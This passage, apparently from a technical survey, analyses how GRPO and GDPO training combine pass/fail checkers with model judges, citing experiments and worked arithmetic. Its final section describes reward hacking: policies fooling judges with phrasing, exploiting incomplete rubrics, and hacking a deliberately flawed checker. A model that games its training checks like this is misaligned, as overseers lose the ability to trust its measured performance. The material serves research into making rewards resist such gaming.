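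Within any one group, GDPO is still a weighted sum. Dividing each signal by its spread gives the signal with the larger spread a smaller relative weight, so equal weights in GDPO act here like weights of about 0.39 on the check and 0.61 on a 0 to 1 judge. This gives correctness less priority than the plain sum did, which is why C moves from −0.26 to slightly above zero. Equal weights after standardization give the two signals equal influence in each group, which may not be what a trainer wants from a checker and a judge.

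### The argument about collapsing rewards

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with a different problem, which they call reward collapse. If two answers are scored on two pass/fail rewards and their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071 (using the sample standard deviation). If the totals are 0 and 2, GRPO gives the same advantages, although the second answer now passes on both rewards. GDPO gives ±1.4142 in the second case, which is twice as large.

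This is a real loss of information, but it comes from having only two answers, and a single graded reward suffers from it too.

Liu and colleagues' three-answer example doesn't work as described. The answers earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages. But the second reward is always 1 minus the first, so at equal weights the standardized values cancel and GDPO also gives every answer zero.

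If four answers score (1, 0, 0, 0) on the first reward and (0, 1, 1, 0) on the second, the first three each total 1, and GRPO treats them alike. GDPO gives 0.73 to the first and 0.42 to the next two, because success on the first reward is rarer in this group.

*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to graded rewards. It proves that, for fixed competing answers, summing before standardizing makes an answer's advantage depend only on its total, so the training update treats different mixes with the same total identically. But a sum is meant to do this, since a trainer who has decided that a pass is worth 8.6 rubric points wants two answers with the same total to count as equally good. The objection is strong only when nobody chose the exchange rate and it was simply a result of the two scales.

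Their experiment comes closest to testing decoupling on judged scores. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images with three rewards from model-based judges, each from 0 to 1: the share of a caption's claims that are correct, the share of a reference caption that it covers, and the quality of its language. Before this training, the model scored 43.3 on DCScore, a benchmark of correctness and completeness. Standardizing each reward separately raised the score to 52.0, while standardizing their sum lowered it to 38.0. The order was the same on two other caption benchmarks.

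The drop below the untrained model is surprising because the three signals have identical ranges. The average caption length also fell from 131 to 96, whereas the full method raised it to 203. A run without the length rule, which zeroes the language reward for captions that are much too short or too long, gave similar results, with a DCScore of 39.0 and an average length of 81. So the other rewards in the sum may have outweighed the one that kept captions from shrinking, though Ye and colleagues don't measure which reward dominated.

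*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) describes another failure, which occurs when two rewards disagree within a group. Their sum then barely varies, and dividing by its small spread turns trivial differences into large advantages. Suppose two answers pass and each get 0.1 from the judge, while two others fail and get 1.0 and 0.9. The totals are 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, which GRPO converts to advantages of +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. GDPO gives roughly 0, 0, +0.11 and −0.12, so the group hardly affects the update.

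Anyone who wants correctness first would prefer GRPO's ranking here, since it at least puts the passes on top. But in Chen and colleagues' training on questions about images, GDPO beat GRPO by about 2% in average accuracy.

### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues tested the scale problem most directly on tool calling, where a model must pick the right function and fill in its arguments. The format reward is 0 or 1, while the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, depending on how many tool names, parameter names and parameter values match the reference. They trained for 100 steps with four answers per prompt and averaged five runs. One variant of GRPO subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

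| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO has a consistent but modest lead over GRPO, with accuracy 2.6 points higher on the smaller model and 1.7 points higher on the larger. Its format gain on the larger model is only 0.6 points.

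The run without the division should suffer less from collapse, since totals of 0 and 1 now give ±0.5 and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.0. Its correctness reward climbed about as high as GDPO's, but the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the difference in scales is a simpler possible explanation. The untrained model almost never produces the right format, so most groups of four contain no example to reinforce. When one does appear, its 1-point advantage competes with a correctness reward that spans 6 points. If all four answers have the same correctness score, the division in ordinary GRPO enlarges the remaining format difference to the size a correctness difference would have, but without the division it stays small.

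This matters for anyone who drops the division, as Damani and colleagues did. Dropping it suited them because their gate yields a single bounded reward. In a sum of signals with different spreads, the signal with the smallest spread may have little effect on training.

### What standardizing costs

The spread that GDPO removes is sometimes deliberate. The fixed bands in the section on check-first ordering amount to c + 0.2j, where the 0.2 limits the judge's influence. If a trainer gives GDPO the check and 0.2j as two signals, standardization cancels the 0.2 and the judge counts as much as the check. To keep the check's priority, the trainer has to set it in the weights that GDPO applies after standardizing.

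Standardizing each score also magnifies small differences between the judge's scores, which might be noise. Suppose 8 of 16 answers pass, and the judge gives every answer 0.7 except for one pass at 0.6 and one fail at 0.8. The judge's standard deviation is 0.035, so those two scores become −2.83 and +2.83. At equal weights, the failed answer gets 2.83 − 1.00 = +1.83, the highest advantage in the group, and the passing answer gets −1.83, the lowest. If the raw scores were added first and the total then standardized, the passing answer would get +0.82 and the failed one −0.82.

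With equal weights and both scores on a 0 to 1 scale, no fail can beat a pass. Standardization removes that guarantee, but a large enough check weight restores it. After standardization, the judge's highest and lowest scores in a group of G are at most √(2G) standard deviations apart, and the check scores of a pass and a fail always differ by at least 2. A check weight more than √(G/2) times the judge's weight therefore prevents a fail from beating a pass in any mixed group. That means a ratio above 2 for groups of eight and above 2.83 for groups of 16.

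GDPO implementations usually add a tiny constant to each standard deviation before dividing. Chen and colleagues rely on it for a reward that is nearly constant in a group, such as a format score that is always 1. An exactly constant signal then comes out as zero, but the tiny constant has almost no effect on a standard deviation of 0.035. Adding 0.1 instead would shrink the 2.83 in the example to 0.74. But 0.1 is a sensible amount only for a judge that scores from 0 to 1, so the trainer again has to choose a number that fits the scale.

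Standardizing the check causes a similar problem. When one answer in eight passes, its standardized check result is √7, or about 2.65, and each of the seven fails gets −0.38. That strong push is appropriate if the passing answer is as good as B. If it is an A, the push is toward a bad method, and even a judge's score one standard deviation below average only cuts it to 1.65. When seven pass and one fails, the fail gets −2.65, which is harsh if the checker rejected a valid answer over its units. Ordinary GRPO on the check alone already does this, and decoupling preserves the effect in full, whatever the judge's scale.

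### When every answer passes or every answer fails

In a unanimous group, where every answer passes or every answer fails, the judge's weight cancels, as λ did in the conditional bonus. Suppose four answers fail with judge scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With a judge's weight of w, their rewards are a constant plus 0.1w, 0.2w, 0.3w and 0.4w. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.112w, cancels w. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 whether w is 0.9 or 0.001, so narrowing the judge's band doesn't reduce its effect in these groups.

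An answer with a wrong number and a weak method therefore gets +1.34. This is more than B got from the plain sum in the voting group, even though B had the right number and a nearly perfect rubric score.

Groups in which every answer passes become common as the policy improves. If each answer passes independently with probability 0.9, about 43% of groups of eight are all passes, as are about 19% of groups of 16. A judge given a tiny weight so that it only breaks ties will therefore determine the whole update on a large share of prompts late in training. Whether this is a problem depends on the judge. Its purpose is to improve the method among answers that pass, but a full-sized update driven by the difference between scores of 0.90 and 0.91 is mostly noise.

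GDPO handles this better than GRPO because it applies the weights after standardizing within the group, then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This has little to do with collapse. Suppose one batch contains the voting group and the four failed answers, with weights of 1 on the check and 0.2 on the judge. The failed answers' advantages are ±0.27 and ±0.09 before the last step, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation of 0.75 gives ±0.36 and ±0.12. B, in the voting group, gets +1.57. The judge's small weight therefore limits its influence in unanimous groups, though the weight would cancel again if the entire batch were unanimous.

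Dropping the division has a similar effect. The best of the four failed answers would then get a reward of 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. With a judge on a 0 to 10 scale, however, the same answer would get 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the trainer has to adjust for the scales by hand.

### Frozen statistics

Another remedy is to measure each signal's mean and spread once, before reinforcement learning starts, and keep them fixed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quark Medical Alignment* for a medical assistant at Alibaba, trained with a mix of rules, reward models and rubrics. They sample many answers from the starting policy on a validation set and record each reward's mean and standard deviation. They then subtract that mean from every later score, divide by that standard deviation, and clip the result, for example at ±5. They argue that statistics computed during training shift too fast in the early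 steps, so the policy would be optimizing a reward that keeps changing.

This gives a weighted sum whose weights come from a measurement. Suppose the starting policy passes 30% of the time, so the check has a standard deviation of 0.458, and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. A pass is then worth 0.2 / 0.458 = 0.44 of the judge's full range, or 8.7 of the 20 rubric points, and it keeps that value for the rest of training. C would still beat A because its lead is 11 points, but the trainer could see that in advance and raise the check's weight.

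This avoids the worst of the noise problem. If the judge later gives nearly every answer 0.7, dividing by the original standard deviation of 0.2 keeps small differences between scores small. The clip also limits the effect of very rare passes. With a starting pass rate of 2%, a pass would standardize to 7, and the clip reduces it to 5.

But the frozen spread is measured across all prompts, while GRPO only uses differences within a prompt. If a judge's scores vary a lot between easy and hard questions but little among answers to the same question, dividing by the frozen spread gives the judge too little influence. And if GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation afterwards, the judge's weight cancels in unanimous groups as before.

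Xu and colleagues don't compare frozen statistics with the alternatives, so there is no direct evidence that freezing is better. They first tried combining frozen statistics with a scheme that adjusted the weights at each step so that every reward made up the same share of the total. Format scores rose quickly, so the scheme cut their weight and raised the weight on medical reasoning, which the model couldn't yet improve. That mostly amplified noise, the format scores fell, and the cycle began again. Image-search calls collapsed between steps 200 and 400.

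A second scheme gave more weight to rewards that were far below target or showed low confidence, and less weight to rewards that duplicated each other. On 100 hard questions, senior physicians found 9 severe errors in answers from the model trained with it, against 21 for the equal-share scheme. Signals that contribute equally to the reward can still differ in how hard they are to learn, which is also why the length reward improved faster than correctness in Liu and colleagues' experiments, even under GDPO.

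### Keeping only the order

Converting scores to ranks removes their scale. *GOPO* replaces rewards with evenly spaced advantages because reward models are trained on pairwise comparisons, so they learn which of two answers is better, but the size of the gap between their scores is much less reliable.

In comparisons judged by GPT-5, models trained this way mostly won 50% to 60% of the time against models trained with GRPO for the same number of steps. They also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. Some of that speedup may come from larger gradient steps. According to the paper's derivation, evenly spaced ranks multiply the noise variance of the gradient by 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)), which is 1.71 for the groups of eight used in training, and both methods ran at the same learning rate. The experiments also used scores from only one reward model and did not combine them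 with a checker.

Ranking after the sum doesn't solve the scale problem. With the judge on the 0 to 10 scale, the totals for A, B, C and D are 5, 10, 9.5 and 2, so C ranks second and gets +0.67, while A ranks third and gets −0.67. To remove the scale, the trainer has to rank the judge's scores alone, before adding the check. Standardizing those ranks and adding the standardized check gives A 0.55, B 1.45, C 0.34 and D −2.34. C scores higher than under GDPO because ranking treats its 0.05 lead over B as equal to B's 0.5 lead over A.

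Niu and colleagues avoid this by sorting on the check first, so they need no weight to convert between the two scores. Their small rank bonus is still subject to the cancelling in unanimous groups, where only their clip on advantages limits the effect.

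## Whether a failed answer should earn any reward

In the voting example, a gate gives no reward to either failed answer, while a weighted sum or a check-first ordering gives C a higher reward than D because C's method is sound.

One argument for rewarding C is that, for many prompts, every answer the model samples fails the check. *VeriGate* reports that this happened with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of the prompts in a harder set. One pass of ordinary GRPO through the data lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. Under a strict gate, the policy learns nothing from those prompts. The other argument is that the checker may be wrong about C.

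The argument against is that a policy can get better at failing, with more persuasive method sections and no better numbers.

### Failed answers that were correct

How many failed answers deserve credit depends on the checker. The 750 hard-to-verify math answers that Tao and colleagues collected illustrate the range. Their accuracy figures imply that about 52% of the answers were correct, which lets us work out the last column.

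| Checker | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Failed answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 10.1% | 0.3% | about 49% |
| Rule from a math-checking library | 38.6% | 1.6% | about 40% |
| Small model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | about 36% |
| Better rule | 68.4% | 0.0% | about 25% |

Even with the best of these checkers, a quarter of the answers that would get zero reward under a gate were correct. These problems are unusually hard to check, so correct answers should make up a smaller share of the rejected ones on ordinary problems.

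### HERO's training results

HERO, which gives passes and fails separate reward bands, is the best-tested way of rewarding failed answers. Tao and colleagues used it to train two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both started with a short warm-up on 2,000 correct solutions written by the base model. GRPO then compared 8 answers per problem for the smaller model and 16 for the larger.

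Each of the three training sets had 2,000 problems. One set was easy to verify, one was hard to verify, and one was half of each. A problem counted as easy to verify if its generated solution passed the checker, and hard to verify if the solution failed. The hard set therefore probably includes problems that were difficult to solve, as well as problems whose answers are awkward to check.

Each model was tested on four sets with easily checked answers and two sets where a GPT model compared the answer with the reference. The baselines were GRPO with only the check and GRPO with only the reward model. Here is the average accuracy on each kind of test.

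| Training set | Reward | 4B, easy to verify | 4B, hard to verify | 8B, easy to verify | 8B, hard to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Warm-up only | 48.2% | 47.1% | 33.3% | 27.0% |
| Easy | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 28.7% |
| | Check | 58.3% | 57.1% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% | 40.1% | 32.6% |
| Hard | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% | 35.4% | 30.9% |
| | Check | 47.4% | 54.2% | 34.6% | 27.8% |
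| | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% | 41.0% | 34.6% |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% | 35.6% | 30.1% |
| | Check | 56.1% | 58.9% | 35.4% | 28.2% |
| | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% | 40.2% | 33.2% |

HERO has the highest average in all twelve comparisons. It also didn't teach the 4-billion-parameter model to settle for answers that fail the check but score well with the judge, at least on the easy set. After 300 steps, 75% to 78% of the model's answers passed the check with HERO, compared with about 63% with check-only training.

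For the smaller model, HERO's lead over the better baseline was smallest on the hard training set, at 1.7 and 2.3 points, compared with 3.7 and 9.2 on the easy set. Its lead should have been largest on the hard set if its main benefit came from rewarding correct answers that the checker rejects. The larger model showed the opposite pattern. Tao and colleagues attribute the small gains to the many groups in which every answer failed, where HERO can learn only from the reward model.

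A more lenient checker can achieve some of HERO's gain without rewarding failed answers. When a 7-billion-parameter language model replaced the rule as the pass/fail checker on the hard training set, the smaller policy scored 55.6% on the easy-to-verify tests, 8.2 points above the rule and only 1.2 below HERO. On the easy training set, where the rule makes fewer mistakes, the same swap lowered the score by 0.2 points, while HERO raised it by 3.7. So HERO's gain seems to come only partly from compensating for a bad checker.

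It's unclear which checker the training used. The results are labeled with the better rule, but the appendix names the library that passed only 38.6% of correct answers.

### Plain blends and the scale question

Tao and colleagues also tried a fixed weighted sum of the check and the reward model's score, training the smaller model on the easy set. The second column of results below is labeled "hard-to-verify", but its HERO score matches the score on only one of the two hard tests, which has 250 problems, so a difference of 0.4 points is one problem.

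| Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Check alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Blend, weight 0.1 on the check | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Blend, weight 0.5 on the check | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Blend, weight 0.9 on the check | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO without prompt weights | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The blends do about as well as the check alone, and HERO beats all of them even without the extra weight it gives to some prompts. These results may be weaker evidence against weighted sums than they appear, because the paper gives no formula for the blends and doesn't specify whether the reward model's scores were rescaled before being added.

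That omission matters a lot because the same paper treats scores from 1 to 7 as possible pass marks for this reward model. Raw scores can therefore differ by several points, which is enough to cause inversions at equal weights. If the scores were raw, the experiment mostly shows the effect of unequal scales.

If the reward model's scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the blend with 0.9 on the check is a check-first ordering. The reward model gets one ninth of the check's weight, compared with one tenth in HERO's bands at the width used for this training set. The two rules would then be nearly the same, so HERO's 6-point lead on the easy tests would have to come from stretching the scores within each set, from the prompt weights, or from chance. Whether or not the scores were rescaled, the comparison doesn't show that a well-scaled weighted sum does worse than HERO.

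### Grading only the failures

The most direct evidence on rewarding failed answers comes from turning off grading among the passes, among the failures, or both. With neither group graded, the smaller model scored 59.4% on the easy tests and 62.2% on the hard one. Grading only the passes gave 60.3% and 65.2%, grading only the failures gave 61.4% and 68.4%, and grading both gave 62.0% and 73.2%.

Grading the failures helped about twice as much as grading the passes. The run with neither kind of grading scored about a point above the check-only baseline on both tests, although its reward should be nearly the same. That point may come from the prompt weights or from ordinary variation between runs, so the differences on the easy tests are weak evidence. The 6-point gain on the hard test, about 15 problems, is harder to dismiss.

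Tao and colleagues also varied the width of the bands, using the same value for both α and β:

| Training set | Test | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy to verify | 62.0% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Easy | Hard to verify | 73.2% | 69.8% | 68.6% |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 56.4% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 68.8% | 71.4% | 69.6% |

Narrow bands worked best when the checker was reliable, and somewhat wider bands worked best when it was often wrong. This fits the idea that failed answers should influence training more when the checker wrongly rejects more of them. The headline results use the best width for each training set, apparently chosen on the same tests, so they are probably slightly too high. A reward model with ten times as many parameters made almost no difference, scoring 62.8% and 71.4%.

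The graded signal in these experiments comes from a reward model trained on math problems with checkable answers, not from a rubric judge. Its score is close to a second opinion on whether the answer is correct, so it is well suited to finding correct answers that the checker rejected. A rubric judge that scores C's research design would give credit for something other than correctness, and we can't tell from the math results how useful that credit is. Tao and colleagues make no claim for open-ended tasks, and they warn that an unreliable checker would sort answers into the wrong bands.

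### The case for paying nothing

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* takes the opposite position after a training run went wrong. Its method, SMITH, trains a model to write small software tools. Each tool consists of a Python function and a schema, which is a description of the function's name and inputs that another model needs in order to call it. The reward in that run had three parts:

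- A structural checker gave up to 1 point if the schema matched the code.
- An evaluator model used the tool on held-out questions and gave the fraction it answered correctly.
- A 30-billion-parameter judge scored the tool's quality, and this score had a weight of 0.5.

Over the first five updates, the share of tools that failed the structural check fell from 34.9% to 2.6%. It then jumped to 23.9% at step 6 and 28.6% at step 7. The model had begun splitting its code into several helper functions, and the schema often named a function that didn't exist. The structural checker gave such tools 0, but the judge's scoring code only halved their scores.

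The paper calls this mismatch a "gradient leak". In its example, a broken tool that gets 0.4 from the judge still earns a reward of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The update therefore makes that tool more likely if the other tools in the group average less than 0.2.

This arithmetic is correct, but it probably doesn't explain the failure. After the halving, a broken tool could earn at most 0.25, while the average tool at step 5 earned well over 1, so the leak could reinforce a broken tool only in a group where nearly everything failed. More importantly, according to the paper, tools that failed the structural check never reached the judge, so the run effectively already had a gate.

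The paper's other explanation is more convincing. The judge gave *working* tools high scores for having several well-named helper functions, and training pushed this style further until the names stopped matching. A gate can't prevent this, because the judge's influence came entirely from answers that passed.

Five design principles came out of the episode:

1. If the checker gives an answer 0 for a fatal error, the judge should give it 0 too.
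2. The judge's prompt should state every condition that the checker enforces, with an example of a violation and its low score.
3. The trainer should log each kind of structural failure separately. The average reward looked healthy until step 5, but an alert at a 10% failure rate would have gone off at step 6.
4. The judge's score should count only if the answer passes, or only to break ties among passing answers.
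5. If a rule can test a property exactly, the checker should test it and not the judge.

The second principle addresses the cause best, since the revised prompt also marks down working tools that are cluttered with helper functions. No experiment tests the principles one at a time, so the advice to gate is based on the arithmetic. The final version of SMITH doesn't fully follow that advice, since its published reward formula still gives half the judge's score to a tool whose schema and code disagree. Having a judge did help, as average accuracy on held-out tasks was 78.3% with it and 67.8% without it.

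The first principle is easiest to accept for the kind of failure that prompted it. A tool with the wrong name in its schema is useless to whoever calls it, even if the code is well written. The equivalent in data analysis is a script that crashes or never reports a number. C is different because its research design would still be right after someone fixed the bug. A trainer could reasonably give no reward for a crash and some reward for a wrong number.

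### Paying a fraction

The soft gate in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (October 2026), which leaves a wrong answer a quarter of its process credit, multiplies that credit by

g = η + (1 − η) · c

where c is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The paper sets η to 0.25, so a right answer keeps all of this credit and a wrong one keeps a quarter. With η at 0 this would be a strict gate, and with η at 1 a plain sum.

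The guarantee that a right answer in the correct format outscores any wrong one follows from the weights:

- A wrong answer can earn 0.25 for format and function signatures. Its tests and other intermediate checks are worth up to 1.80, of which it keeps a quarter, or 0.45. It can earn another 0.75 if its program's output matches the answer it reports. The total is at most 1.45.
- A right answer earns at least 0.10 for format and 1.50 for being right, or 1.60.

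The margin is small. The guarantee holds only if η is below one third. At η = 1, a wrong answer could earn up to 2.80.

The gate doesn't cover the 0.75 for matching the program's output. When every answer in a group is wrong, passing all the unit tests is worth 0.19 (a quarter of 0.75), so an answer that accurately reports its program's wrong result earns four times as much as one whose functions pass their unit tests.

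The guarantee doesn't carry over to the update because the method gives each function in the solution its own advantage. A working helper function in a wrong answer can earn about 0.96, while a broken helper in a right answer earns 0.90 if the program's output doesn't match the reported answer. The update can therefore favor the helper from the wrong answer, which seems sensible because the right answer didn't come from the program submitted with it.

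The same idea works with a judge. If a passing answer earns 1 + j and a failing one earns 0.25j, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 1.40, 1.90, 0.24 and 0.05, and the advantages are about +0.65, +1.29, −0.85 and −1.09. C loses less probability than D, but both lose a lot. In a group where every answer fails, normalization cancels the 0.25, as it would any weight on the judge.

In the experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model went from 43.25% correct after supervised training to 67.50% after reinforcement learning with this reward. The paper doesn't try other values of η, so we can't tell how much the partial credit contributed.

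### Paying only when nothing passes

*VeriGate* (May 2026) pays for failures only in groups with no passing answer. Its graded signal is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. For each group of eight answers:

1. If some answers pass and some fail, the update uses the check alone, exactly as in ordinary GRPO.
2. If all eight fail, the process model's scores replace the check. Each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, so scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 become 1.9, 1.0 and 0.8. The trainer standardizes these sums across every step in the group, and each token gets the advantage of its step.
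3. If all eight pass, the process model stays off, and the advantages are zero.

The gates discussed so far let the judge's score through when an answer passes, but this one lets the graded score through only when no answer in the group passes. Failed answers can therefore earn credit for good steps without ever competing with a passing answer. In the voting group, C and D would both get −1.00, and C would do better than D only if A and B had failed too.

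The paper tests this rule against leaving the process model on all the time. Its table for the 1.5-billion-parameter model lists six math tests, and a simple average of them gives:

| Signal used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Check alone | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, in every group | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| Separate step advantages, in every group | 21.7% |
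| Separate step advantages, only when all answers fail | 27.8% |

Both ways of using the step scores did worse than the check alone when the scores were always on, and better when they were on only for groups where every answer failed. This restriction helped the product most, adding nearly 17 points. This is good evidence that a graded score can help on prompts where every answer fails, even if it does harm elsewhere.

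The gain over the check alone is modest, though, averaging 3.0 percentage points across six tests. Most of it comes from one test, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The paper reports an average improvement of about 20% because it averages the relative gains on each test. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the reported 12% improvement is 1.6 points, and the largest relative gain, from 6.67% to 10.00% on a 30-problem test, is one more correct answer.

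A second experiment combined the two signals on every prompt by adding λ times the check result to each step's score, with λ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Raising λ did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. *VeriGate* presents this as support for keeping the signals apart. But a step's score can be as high as 1, so even at λ = 1 a step in a correct solution may earn no more than a well-scored step in a wrong one. The experiment did not test weights large enough to put correctness clearly first, as HERO's bands do.

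Another experiment comes closest to testing whether a policy can learn from failures alone. It trained a new copy of the model only on the 2,969 MATH problems for which every sampled answer still failed after one round of GRPO. Average accuracy on the six tests was 24.7% with the step scores and 14.9% with the check alone. The paper doesn't give the untrained model's scores, so the step scores may have improved the model or only prevented the damage that training with the check alone caused.

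The pass rate on the training problems stayed close to zero with both rewards, so credit for failures helped on other problems without getting the model to solve the ones it trained on. That fits the worry that the model learns to write failed answers that score well, but it also fits the hope that better reasoning steps carry over to problems within its reach.

In the rule's third case, where all the answers pass, *VeriGate* treats the prompt as already solved, which suits mathematics better than data analysis. In the voting example, a group of eight passing answers might contain several like A, which reached the right number by luck with the wrong design, and the policy would learn nothing from the difference between them and B. A trainer who adopts this rule for a task that a program can only partly check would need to use the judge on those groups too.

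## Which rule holds up when a signal can be gamed

The best rule for combining the checker and the judge depends on which one the policy can fool. Rewarding answers that fail the check is risky because the judge may be wrong about them, and rewarding answers that pass is also risky if the checker is wrong. These errors get worse during training if the policy learns to seek them out. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but performance on the task does not improve.

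### When the judge can be fooled

Suppose the policy finds a phrasing that raises the judge's score by 0.3 without improving the analysis. Under a gate, the phrasing doesn't raise the reward for an answer that fails the check, but under a weighted sum or check-first ordering, it raises the reward for every answer.

The trick may also have a drawback, such as leaving less room to check the code. The next table shows how far the pass rate can fall before the trick stops raising the average reward, assuming the judge's average score is 0.5 without the trick and 0.8 with it, for both passing and failing answers.

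| Rule | Pass rate starts at 10% | Pass rate starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, c·j | 6% | 56% |
| Conditional bonus, c·(1 + 0.5j) | 9% | 80% |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Fixed bands, ±0.1 | 4% | 84% |

At a 10% pass rate, the gate barely rewards the trick, while the equal-weight sum would reward it even if every answer then failed. At 90%, most answers pass, so differences in reward come mainly from the judge, and the gate rewards the trick even at a slightly larger loss of correctness than the sum does. The narrow bands and the conditional bonus hold up better because a pass is worth much more than the trick. But when a whole group passes, the judge's weight cancels out and the trick is reinforced at full strength.

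Tao and colleagues trained on the reward model's score alone, with no checker, using four sets of math problems. They tracked accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. When they trained on the hard-to-verify set, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps and passed 40 by step 150. Accuracy fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to effectively zero by step 150. With a mixture of easy and hard problems, accuracy reached about 80% at step 100 and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. With the two easily checked sets, the reward rose more slowly and accuracy stayed between about 75% and 80%.

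The reward model's scores were probably least reliable on the hard set, which is unlike the problems it learned from. These curves are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where the model trained on the hard set with the same signal scored 79.6% on MATH500. That score may come from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. The paper also reports identical scores on all four easy tests for the judge-only runs on the hard and mixed sets, so one row may be a copying error.

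HERO scored 80.0% on MATH500 after training on the hard set, which suggests that the check limited gaming of the reward model. But the paper plots HERO's accuracy over time only for the easy set, where judge-only training didn't collapse either. On the hard set, many groups contain only failures, and in those groups the reward model determines HERO's whole update.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

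Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish a judge that misapplies the rubric from a rubric that leaves something out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

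| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the reward the policy was learning to earn from the weak judge was false credit. The judge often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that were on topic but never made the required claim. On *HealthBench*, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

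But a strong judge didn't solve the problem. On the medical task, frontier models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubric, which gives 90.2% of its weight to whether an answer contains something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to accuracy or the absence of something undesirable. During training, the share of the first kind that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The evidence is correlational, with one training seed per setting, and the final verdict comes from models rather than doctors.

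A gate wouldn't fix this. In the voting example, 4 of the 20 points are for stating the assumptions that the design needs, and a policy could try to earn them by listing the assumptions of every common design. If the judge accepts the list, A rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and its reward under c·j rises by the same amount. The checker only checks the number, so the rubric has to fix the problem, for instance by deducting points for assumptions that don't apply.

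### When the checker can be fooled

A gate on the checker does not protect against an answer that fools the checker, because that answer passes the gate. Multiplying the two signals can still help if the judge scores the answer near zero.

Damani and colleagues tested this on an arithmetic task of combining three or four integers to reach a target. They used a deliberately flawed checker that an answer can satisfy without solving the problem, and measured true accuracy with a sound one. Their 3-billion-parameter model, trained on the product of the check and the discriminator's score, went from 20% to 60% true accuracy, close to the accuracy of a model trained with the sound checker. It hacked the flawed checker in about 1% of its answers, while models trained on that checker alone did so in more than 96%, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Damani and colleagues think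 the penalty failed because it works token by token, and a hacked answer can reuse most of the starting model's usual tokens.

They also compared multiplying the two signals with adding them, c + D. The two rules performed alike in bug fixing, but only multiplying suppressed the hacking in the arithmetic task. Their explanation is that hacking in the arithmetic task is easy to learn and easy for the discriminator to detect. A detected hack still gets the checker's point under the sum, but its reward falls to nearly zero under the product. In bug fixing, small edits tend to look human, so the discriminator steers the model toward them under either rule.

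To see how large the difference can be, suppose a hack always passes the checker and scores 0.05 on the second signal, while an honest attempt scores 0.5 and is correct 20% of the time.

| Rule | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt | Accuracy above which honesty pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 1.00 | 0.20 | never |
| Product, c·j | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Conditional bonus, c·(1 + j) | 1.05 | 0.30 | 70% |
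| Equal-weight sum, c + j | 1.05 | 0.70 | 55% |
| Sum with double weight on the judge, c + 2j | 1.10 | 1.20 | 10% |
| Check-first, c + 0.2j | 1.01 | 0.30 | 91% |

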